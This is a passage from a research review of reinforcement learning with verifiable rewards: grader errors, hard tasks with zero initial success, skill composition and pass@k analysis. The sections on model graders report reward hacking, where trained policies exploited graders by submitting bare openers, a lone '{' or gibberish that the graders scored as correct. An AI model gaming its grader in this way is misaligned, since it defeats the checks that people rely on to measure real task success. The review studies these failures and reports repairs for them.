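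Other teams found the same weakness. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that the Hugging Face verifier can fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, from Meta, examined 168 answers, such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions, on which that verifier and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed. Human labels agreed with o3 in 94% of the cases. This is strong evidence about the disputed answers, but it doesn't give o3's overall error rate, because the sample excludes every case in which both graders made the same mistake.

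Under GRPO, a false negative not only withholds a reward from a correct solution but also makes that solution less probable. Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are correct and the rule rejects one of them. The accepted rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, and the rejected one gets −0.38 instead of the +1.73 it would have received if both had been accepted.

Huang and colleagues reduced these errors with a hybrid verifier, in which a rule grades every answer and a small language model rechecks those it rejects. They trained a 7B model with each set-up, and its best checkpoint averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks with the rule alone and 57.3% with the hybrid. Training with the hybrid took about a quarter longer. On the science data, where the rule rejected more than half of the correct answers, a hybrid with a different small model raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science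 questions, from 41.4% to 45.0%.

### Empty answers that model graders accept

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the opposite failure by accident. They were training a 7B model with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the grader, which Su and colleagues had used as the teacher. Partway through training, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When they tested the finished model on 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses contained only the words "Thought Process:". The grader had the reference answer to each question, yet it rated about 90% of the responses correct.

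They then tested a range of graders with ten responses that contain no answer, so every acceptance is an error. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." or the word "Solution" in various languages. The table gives each grader's average acceptance rate for these responses over five sets of questions, its highest rate for a single response on a single set, and its agreement with human verdicts on 500 ordinary responses.

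| Grader | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | Kappa with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| 7B grader of Su and colleagues | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |

Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 12.4% on average but 57.7% of blank responses to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. All of these graders date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the newest models. The more lasting result is that agreement with people did not reveal the flaw. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with people at a kappa of 0.88 and still accepted two-thirds of the blank responses.

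Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. As evidence, they report what happened when they removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference. The 72B model's average rate of false acceptance fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, so this tendency cannot be the whole explanation.

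A false positive rate depends on the prompt as well as the grader, and differences in prompt wording may also explain an apparent conflict between the two audits. Huang and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with similar tricks, including empty symbols and gibberish, and it accepted at most about 1% of them in each of the main categories. Their prompt for off-the-shelf graders left out the question and told the grader to reject nonsensical answers.

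They also saw a policy find such a flaw during training. They had fine-tuned a 1.5B grader on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. On the answers that the rule rejects, this raised the grader's recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. They used the grader in the hybrid verifier and, as a check, had GPT-4o grade a sample of responses at each checkpoint. After about 450 iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned grader rose sharply, while the reward based on GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single character such as "{" or long stretches of meaningless text. The rule correctly rejected these responses, but the fine-tuned grader then accepted them.

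The best checkpoint of that run scored 55.6%, barely above the rule alone. On a second mathematics dataset, training with the fine-tuned grader produced a score of 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the rule. On the science questions, the trained model ended slightly below its starting point. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task better.

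### Repairs

Zhao and colleagues trained the 7B grader of Su and colleagues to accept fewer empty responses. They had a model write solutions to 20,000 of the training questions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually restates the task, and labelled these sentences as wrong. Fine-tuning on them together with the original 160,000 verdicts cut the average acceptance rate for empty responses from 1.1% to 0.1%, and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. None of the ten test phrases appeared in the new data, so the grader had learned more than a list of phrases to reject. Its kappa with humans went from 0.91 to 0.90, so the extra negative examples had not made it much stricter with real answers.

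Asking the grader to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was less reliable. It cut the 72B model's rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on the multi-subject questions of Su and colleagues but raised it from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K. The 7B version's overall rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. These results seem to conflict with the large benefit of reasoning that Jayarao and colleagues report, but their judges compared two genuine responses and usually had no reference.

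Huang and colleagues recommend graders that output a verdict directly, because an attacker can steer a grader's written reasoning. The 3B version of xVerify, which works this way, accepted about 1% or less of the main attacks. When they trained a policy with it, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the policy reached 21.7% on the 2024 AIME with no collapse, compared with 15.3% using the rule alone. However, the 72B grader in the audit by Zhao and colleagues also had to reply with a bare YES or NO, and it accepted most empty responses. Training on labelled verdicts probably matters at least as much as leaving out the reasoning, since xVerify and the 7B grader of Su and colleagues were trained on such verdicts and also answered without reasoning.

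### Swapping the verifier and the reward model

These comparisons keep the questions fixed and change the grader. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied both the questions and the grader. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts in each run, with the same algorithm and settings. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions from many subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier with reference answers (a rule for mathematics and a 1.5B model for the web questions) or from a reward model trained on human preferences, which scores the whole response without a reference.

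| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval (code) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 65.8% |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 65.9% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 73.7% |
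| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 79.4% |

In mathematics, replacing the verifier with the reward model lowered scores by one point on MATH500 and about two on the AIME. On an 8B model, the MATH500 score fell further, from 82.4% to 79.8%, but the AIME score rose from 13.5% to 14.9%. Training on chat requests improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics with reference answers. The choice between the verifier and the reward model affected chat scores far more. Arena-Hard scores stayed near 65% with a verifier regardless of the prompts, but rose with the reward model as the prompts became more open-ended.

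The experiment is too small to show that reference answers are dispensable even in mathematics. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 chat prompts already produced most of the gain on MATH500, which suggests that these short runs mainly bring out abilities the starting model already has. Under those conditions, the benefit of a precise grader would be hard to detect. The runs also lasted only 60 iterations of 1,024 rollouts each, whereas the fine-tuned grader in the study by Huang and colleagues remained reliable for about 450 iterations with eight times as many rollouts in each. A reward model that works for 60 iterations may still have a flaw that would show up in a longer run.

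In mathematics, combining the two rewards worked at least as well as using either alone. A model trained first with the verifier on mathematics and then with the reward model on chat scored 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. Each stage used its own 5,000 prompts, so part of this gain may come from the extra training.

### Audits and the responses that training produces

Comparing two graders measures how consistent they are, but they can both make the same mistake. If GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct misread a legal term in the same way, their kappa goes up. The human verdicts that Zhao and colleagues collected partly address this problem, since they come from people who worked without language models. But those people also graded against the reference, so the comparison would not reveal errors in the reference itself, such as the GSM8K solution that arrives at 11 cans of soda instead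 of 14. Graders that look only at the final answer also can't detect when wrong reasoning led to a right answer.

Another weakness in the results of Su and colleagues is that the 72B model used to train their 7B grader also graded the final test, so every accuracy in their table is the rate at which that model approved the answers. Graded the same way, the collapsed model that replied "Thought Process:" would have scored about 90%. Nothing suggests that their own models collapsed like this, but some of the advantage over rules could come from learning to write answers in a form that the 72B model tends to approve. Huang and colleagues report smaller gains for hybrid verifiers, but their results are easier to trust because they used standard benchmarks and a separate evaluation script.

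The other problem is that auditors usually test graders on genuine attempts by existing models, while training shifts the policy towards whatever the grader accepts. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's responses consists only of an opener. A test set of 2,500 responses would have a 78% chance of containing none, and the grader would look sound. The run that collapsed sampled about 120,000 rollouts, so around 12 would have been bare openers even if the policy had never changed. Each time the grader passed one, training made bare openers more likely.

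Testing graders with deliberate attacks helps, but it does not reliably predict which flaws a policy will find. Huang and colleagues' 1.5B grader accepted 24% of empty symbols before fine-tuning and 30% afterwards. Yet the policy trained with the grader that had not been fine-tuned never exploited this flaw and reached 57.3%, the best result on that dataset. They suggest that the policy was too weak to discover the flaw. If so, the same grader could fail with a stronger policy.

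Regrading samples with a second model during training catches an exploit once it appears, unless the exploit also works on the second model. In one training run that used GPT-4o this way, it rejected the exploit's symbols and gibberish. But in tests by Zhao and colleagues, which used a different prompt, GPT-4o accepted 36% of blank responses on GSM8K.

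## Controlled tasks on which the starting model never succeeds

A program can grade answers to a synthetic puzzle without error, so bad grading can't explain a model's failure to learn it. Researchers can also make the puzzle so hard that the starting model never solves it. These experiments isolate the method's second condition, that at least an occasional rollout is correct.

### Step scores that depend on a final success

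Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a search problem on a star-shaped graph, in which several branches run outward from a central node. The model receives a list of the graph's connections, the central node, and the tip of one branch, and must write out the path between those two nodes. The hard version has ten branches, and each path has ten nodes. The reward is 1 for the exact path and 0 for anything else.

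The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved the hard version. A model that could follow a single branch without mistakes would pick the right one about once in ten attempts by guessing, so this model probably could not do even that reliably. Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods:

- Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Every group of five rollouts was an all-wrong group, so it had nothing to learn from.
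- VinePPO scores each step of the chain of thought. It generates a few continuations from just before the step and a few from just after it, and the step's advantage is the change in how often they succeed.
- Progress rewards work in a similar way, but a second model, the prover, writes the continuations.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, which encourages it to vary its attempts.

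All four methods stayed at a success rate of zero, although Prakash and Buvanesh ran the two step-scoring methods about five times as long as the others. The same code worked on an easy version of the task with three branches and paths of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%.

VinePPO failed because its step scores still come from final answers. If no continuation succeeds, the estimated value is zero before and after every step, so every advantage is zero too. A better prover can produce non-zero advantages, and Prakash and Buvanesh tried two that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half of the steps then got non-zero scores, but the model still solved nothing and often filled its output with repeated characters. They suspect that the provers' way of solving the task was too different from the model's own. When nearly every attempt fails, best-of-N-aware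 fine-tuning penalises wrong attempts so heavily that the model again breaks down into repetition.

### Easier instances of the same task

The prover with 65% accuracy had learned the task through plain Dr. GRPO on graphs with five branches and paths of five nodes. It had never trained on a graph with ten branches, yet it solved most of them. Mixing these smaller graphs with the hard ones in equal parts did even better. Other easy graphs did not help:

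| Graphs added to the hard ones | Result on the hard graphs |
|---|---|
| None | Never solved |
| 5 branches, 5 nodes per path | Learned, about 85% |
| 2 branches, 5 nodes per path | Not learned |
| 5 branches, 2 nodes per path | Not learned |
| All three kinds | Learned |

In the two mixes that failed, the average reward levelled off near 0.5, which is what a model earns by solving all the easy graphs and none of the hard ones. The chains of thought show that the model trained on graphs with two branches often explored two branches and then committed to an answer. With two-node paths, the destination is right next to the centre, so the model could look it up in the list. Only the graphs with five branches of five nodes required it to follow a branch to the end, go back and try another, as the hard graphs do. Once a model has learned such routines, it can search by combining a few of them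 instead of thousands of individual tokens, which makes a correct rollout much more likely.

Prakash and Buvanesh recommend adding every easier instance available, since it is hard to know in advance which ones will help. Their mix of all three kinds succeeded, so the unhelpful examples did not stop the helpful ones from working. But that mix contained the useful graphs, and another broad mix could still lack the routine that a hard task needs. They also found that supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions helped, but they excluded it from the comparison because they wanted to study training without such solutions.

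In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that structure mattered as much as difficulty. They built a benchmark called DELTA, part of which comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game. The player designs a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for these factories, so no model could have seen it before. Their target puzzles, a family called HAS, require a factory that accepts robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as GGRBB.

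In one experiment, a model trained on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The first family involves checking whether a tape matches a pattern, and the second involves reading the tape as a binary number and checking whether it is large enough. The model mastered the target family almost completely after training on the pattern puzzles, but its success rate there stayed low after the number puzzles.

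### Partial credit from test cases

The main experiment by Sun and colleagues did not use easier puzzles. Their starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the 100 target puzzles in the test set, with 128 attempts at each. Its true success rate may not have been zero, since this result is compatible with an average of about one in 4,000. GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed every test case.

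They then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This share rose for about 100 steps, but fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. Finally, they switched a model from this warm-up back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. The rate then rose sharply, and the finished model solved the whole test set. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, meaning sudden success after a long apparent stagnation.

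The model probably received some reward during the long plateau. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts. At a success rate of 0.1%, more than half of the steps would contain at least one correct program. The warm-up may have helped mainly by raising the success rate from almost zero to a level at which ordinary training had some correct programs to reinforce.

Test cases provide information that a single reference answer does not. They can show that one wrong program handles six cases out of ten and another only two, even if no program has ever passed them all. VinePPO had no such independent source of information in the graph search, which may explain why partial rewards failed there and worked for Sun and colleagues. Even with test cases, on a harder Manufactoria family called PREPEND, the share of tests passed rose modestly and then stalled, and no program ever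 passed every test.

### Composing functions the model already knows

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model the parts of a task, then tested whether reinforcement learning could teach it to combine them. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string, for instance by removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote solutions with the function definitions in its prompts. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it had to memorise what each function does.

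In the second stage, the model had to predict the output of nested functions such as func_2(func_16(x)) and received a reward only for the correct string. The test problems used a separate set of functions, which the model knew only from the first stage.

| Training in the second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
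| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

On problems with four functions, accuracy rose from about 1% to 15%, though the model had trained on at most two. Before the second stage, more than half of the failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the nesting. This error disappeared afterwards, and most failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

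The experiment also needed supervised training on every part, and two-function problems that the model could already solve some of the time. It therefore shows that practice on problems a model sometimes solves can help it solve harder ones, but not that reinforcement learning can work when the model never succeeds at the start. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found that reinforcement learning had a similar advantage over fine-tuning on correct solutions in a task of rewriting strings of symbols, where they controlled all of the model's earlier training. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved new problems that the starting model rarely solved even with far more samples, while the fine-tuned model improved early and then levelled off.

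A model that can solve each part of a problem may still not learn to combine the parts through reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of three to five algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Results improved only when the earlier supervised data included some two-problem chains. Models without such examples could solve each problem separately but did not improve on the chains. The paper notes that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. The difference may be because Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with two-problem chains, while *Select and Improve* began with three-problem chains, on which a model that has never combined problems may get no reward.

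*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports that explanation. On chains of four string functions, direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on composed problems reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to about 50% with half the token budget of the direct run.

### Hard examples learned late and at a cost

A starting model that already does some things well may also be slower to learn others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested this with MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They first trained a network on labelled images in which the frequency of the i-th most common digit was proportional to i^(−β). With β = 1.2, the most common digit makes up about 41% of the images and the rarest under 3%. They then trained the network further with GRPO on data dominated by common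 digits, data dominated by rare digits, or an even mix, giving a reward of 1 for naming the correct digit.

Nguyen and colleagues found that pass@k fell during reinforcement learning when they started with the pretrained network, but not when they started with a randomly initialised one. Training on rare digits raised pass@k at first, but pass@k later fell as the network forgot the common digits. The more uneven the original data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits and the fewer parameters changed during reinforcement learning. They call this primacy bias, because what the network learned first interferes with what it learns later.

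They then checked whether language models behave in the same way. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on different parts of MATH, sorted by how often the model solved each problem, and measured pass@128 on three other sets of problems:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
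| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems avoided most of the losses, but the gains were tiny, amounting to one problem in 500 on MATH-500. When Nguyen and colleagues extended this training to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 dropped, but pass@128 on problems that the starting model had never solved kept rising. Some of that rise could be luck, because a model that fails a problem 128 times may solve it in the next 128 attempts. But training on all the problems did not produce a comparable increase, so luck cannot explain all of it. So an average over easy and hard problems can fall even while a model learns to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

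Nguyen and colleagues attribute the slow learning to the small changes that reinforcement learning makes to a model's internal features. For four publicly released models trained with reinforcement learning, a linear approximation around the starting parameters reproduced the trained model's behaviour almost exactly. The same approximation failed badly for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning. Because these models come from different developers and training runs, the comparison does not control for the amount or content of training. The results are consistent with the digit experiment but do not establish that slow learning has the same cause in language models.

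### Correct rollouts that do not help

A model can fail to learn a hard problem even when it sometimes answers it correctly during training. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three small models on mathematics problems and tracked the problems whose initial success rate was below 10%. They counted a problem as unlearnable if at least one rollout had been correct during training but the success rate was still below 10% afterward.

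| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No correct rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The shares do not add up to 100% because Chen and colleagues counted only problems that fell into the first or second group in all three training runs. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, and a problem that improves from 1% to 9% would still count as unlearnable. Even so, the average reward on the problems classed as unlearnable stayed low throughout training.

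Chen and colleagues tested whether some problems were unlearnable because correct rollouts were too rare. They sampled 32 rollouts per problem and kept one correct and seven wrong ones, reusing earlier correct rollouts when necessary. Every problem then gave the same amount of positive signal, but the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained. It also remained when they used groups of 64 rollouts, removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, or fine-tuned on correct solutions from another model.

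Rollouts that reached the correct answer often contained poor reasoning. In one problem, the task is to find the volume of a region in space, which is 32. In one rollout, the model describes the region as a flat square, computes its area as 256, and multiplies by one eighth without justification to get 32. Rewarding a lucky answer like this does not teach the model to find volumes.

Chen and colleagues also compared the parameter updates that different problems would produce. Easy problems produced similar updates, while the updates from unlearnable problems had little in common with each other or with those from any other group. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5 write similar problems that need the same strategy, and subproblems whose answers lead directly to the solution. The model learned the subproblems faster than most hard problems, but learning them helped little with the original problems.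 Two models given an extra stage of ordinary training on 20 billion tokens had more similar updates across problems, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether those models could then learn the unlearnable problems.

### Rare solutions in a real mathematical problem

The Andrews–Curtis conjecture, from 1965, provides a test with a perfect grader and extremely rare rewards. It concerns presentations of the trivial group, the group with only one element. A presentation describes a group with symbols and equations, for instance the symbols x and y with the equations x³ = y⁴ and xyx = yxy. The conjecture states that a few kinds of simple moves, such as combining two equations, can reduce every presentation of the trivial group with equally many symbols and equations to the simplest one, which for two symbols is x = 1 and y = 1.

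A computer can immediately check a proposed sequence of moves, but finding one that works is hard. With two symbols there are 12 possible moves at each step, which gives about 4 × 10²¹ sequences of 20 moves. Some presentations need far longer sequences, and no intermediate step reliably indicates progress, since an equation may have to get longer before it can get shorter.

In *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning*, Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 1,190 presentations that mathematicians had proposed as possible counterexamples. The network was not a language model and had no earlier training on text. It did better than a search that tries all short sequences first, but not better overall than a greedy search that always explores the shortest presentations first. The network solved two presentations that their search programs had at first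 failed to solve. One differs by a single letter from a presentation equivalent to the example above, which had resisted decades of attempts.

In *The Two-Hump Problem*, Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all of these presentations are either easy or out of reach. An improved greedy search solved 604 of the 1,190 after examining at most 10,000 presentations each. A hundred times as much searching solved only 36 more, and a further tenfold increase solved no others. A model that masters the easy presentations therefore has few intermediate ones to move on to. Applying random moves to the solved form does not produce intermediate ones, because greedy search easily undoes the moves.

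Fagan and colleagues combined many basic moves into single larger ones, which made the greedy search about 1,600 times more efficient. They also generated training problems of intermediate difficulty, using a mathematical transformation that disguises an easy presentation as a hard one with a known solution. With these methods they solved over 100 more presentations in the benchmark, leaving 550 unsolved. Greedy search with the larger moves accounts for all 640 solved presentations, so better moves seem to have extended the range of solvable problems more than learning did. Because the conjecture was still open, some of the remaining 550 might have no solution, in which case the success rate on them is exactly zero.

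### Whether easy and hard problems share parts

These results are easier to reconcile if the benefit of easier problems depends on whether the model's procedure for solving them also works on the hard ones. Training on five-branch graphs produced a routine that also solves ten-branch graphs, whereas the model trained on two-branch graphs learned to stop after two branches. The theory of implicit curricula predicts that learning will pass from easy to hard problems when the same procedure works on both. This condition also explains why adding an easy problem may be useless or even do harm, as it did in a two-problem test of a training method called POPE.

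People's judgments of similarity are a poor guide to which problems share parts. The similar problems that GPT-5 wrote call for the same strategy as the unlearnable ones, but the trained model's updates on the two sets differed greatly. In the Andrews–Curtis problem, changing one letter can turn a solvable presentation into one that nobody can solve.

A model must also have the component skills before it can combine them. Yuan and colleagues found that practice in composing string functions improved results in Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, but only for a model that had already learned the basics of the game. That model's accuracy with three numbers rose from 17% to 35%, while a model without the basics failed completely. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), two models received the same reinforcement learning data. The model that had the component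 skills still outperformed its starting version when each was given 512 attempts per problem. The other model's advantage over its starting version had disappeared by 32 attempts.

Training a model on separate skills does not ensure that it can combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills separately and found that in almost all cases they could not solve problems requiring both. Sun and colleagues had better results with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on single features, such as a moving box or gravity, their model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them. They suggest that skills are easier to combine in programming because the model can merge separate pieces of code, while a mathematical problem may need a new line of reasoning. The model's success rate stayed near zero on simulations that required a new kind of insight, such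 as finding conditions for perfectly periodic motion.

### Limits of small tasks as evidence about large models

A large model may already know many of the parts that researchers had to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a task that looks entirely new may be within its reach. Its developers usually cannot list those parts or say which ones a hard problem needs. They also cannot always generate easier versions of a real problem, as researchers can with a synthetic task.

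A small model's success rate is also weak evidence of how a larger one would perform. Prakash and Buvanesh expect that a larger model would fail in the same way on a sufficiently hard graph, but they tested only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, using pairs of existing mathematics problems joined so that the second needs the answer to the first. Training on these pairs improved accuracy on chains of three problems. The largest model reached 78%, compared with 58% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. This supports learning by composition at that scale, but since 58% is far from zero, the experiment did not test whether the method works when a model never succeeds at the start.

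Controlled tasks also cannot show how common such barriers are in the data used to train large models. Chen and colleagues found no correct rollout for 24% to 47% of their hard problems, but those shares depend on the models, the dataset and the number of samples. And every puzzle in these experiments had an exact grader at every level of difficulty, so a model that found a correct solution always received a reward.

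## Comparing trained models with their starting points

Reinforcement learning usually raises a model's accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model can solve new problems or only solves the same ones more often. If training only makes the starting model's correct solutions more frequent, it can't help with problems that the starting model never solves.

### Pass@k curves that cross

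Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. In mathematics they drew up to 1,024 answers per problem from each version, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. If c of n answers are correct, they estimate pass@k as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

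where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong.

The trained models did better than their starting models on every mathematics benchmark when each had one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32B starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

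Yue and colleagues also trained a 7B model themselves, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
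| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model could solve about 43 fewer test problems in 256 attempts than the starting model could. It could also solve fewer of the problems it was trained on. The choice of algorithm made little difference. Five alternatives to GRPO gave pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7% on the test problems, three of them slightly higher than the starting model's.

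On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7B starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Results were similar on one block of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, losing four and gaining one. Yue and colleagues also found that the starting model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though they tested this on only two problems. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models.

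Distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model's full chains of thought, gave a different result. DeepSeek distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B using solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled model's pass@k stayed clearly above the starting model's at every k. So a 7B model can learn to solve more problems from a stronger model's worked solutions. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the teacher from that of the amount of training, because the distilled model and the one trained by reinforcement learning come from different developers and were trained on different data.

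### What a large number of attempts can show

A problem counts as solvable at a given k only if its success rate is high enough for a correct answer to turn up. The table gives the chance of at least one success for three values of k that appear in these studies:

| Success rate per attempt | k = 8 | k = 256 | k = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 92% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 2.5% | 56% |
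| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.03% | 0.8% |

At k = 256, a success rate of one in a million looks the same as zero. If training raised it to 1%, the problem would look newly solvable, and if training lowered another problem's rate from 1% to 0.01%, that problem would look no longer solvable. Pass@k can therefore prove that the starting model can solve a problem, but not that it cannot. A high pass@k is also not useful by itself, because picking the correct answer out of hundreds of wrong ones takes a reliable grader.

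Guessing also inflates pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of the problems in 256 attempts, 64% in 1,024 and nearly all of them in 8,192. Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out by hand. They removed 12 of the 30 problems from 2024 because a model could sometimes guess the answer without reasoning, then read the successful solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The starting model had solved seven of these. It had at least one valid chain of thought for five, none for the sixth, and the seventh was ambiguous.

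*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoT-Pass@K, a metric that counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. An 8B model from DeepSeek judges each chain of thought several times. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems, using up to 1,024 attempts. With ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up as k increased, as in the earlier study. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every k on both the 2024 and the 2025 AIME.

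The lead nearly vanished on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because its training problems all had whole-number answers, while many Minerva questions concern physics and have free-form answers. The result also depends on an 8B judge, which may favor the orderly style of trained models, although the team read some of the rejected chains and agreed with the judge. The two AIME findings are compatible because Yue and colleagues removed the easily guessed problems before their analysis, and the stricter metric should change the result most on those problems.

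A program is much harder to guess, because it has to pass a set of unit tests. Nvidia trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a distilled model. Using the ordinary metric, Wen and colleagues found that it stayed ahead of that starting model at up to 1,024 attempts on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench. The crossing that Yue and colleagues saw in code therefore does not always occur.

### Answers that run out of tokens

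A rollout that reaches the token limit before giving an answer scores 0, even if its reasoning was sound so far. Starting models often write longer or less disciplined answers than trained ones, so a tight limit hurts them more. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, measured the effect with DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained from a distilled 1.5B model, on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

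| Token limit | Starting model cut off | Trained model cut off | Trained model's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points (k = 64) |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (k = 256) |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (k = 64) |

More than half of the apparent gain at the tightest limit came from the starting model running out of tokens. Whether the curves crossed also depended on the limit. They did not cross at 8,000 tokens, and at 16,000 the crossing was too small to distinguish confidently from chance. Only the crossing at 32,000 tokens passed Yang's test, which requires clear evidence of both a lead at some small k and a deficit at some larger k.

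Chen Yang applied the same test to four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used, with a limit of 8,000 tokens. All four curves crossed, between k = 25 and k = 74, but only the 7B model's crossing passed the test. It passed narrowly, and failed after a correction for the number of models tested. The other crossings may still be real, because the deficit after a crossing is usually one or two percentage points, and a test on 1,000 problems will often miss a difference of that size. For a 1.5B model outside this group, tested with a limit of 16,000 tokens, Yang estimated that reliably finding the deficit would take about 8,000 problems. Benchmarks with 30 problems are far too small to do so, however many answers one draws for each.

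### Longer training on more varied tasks

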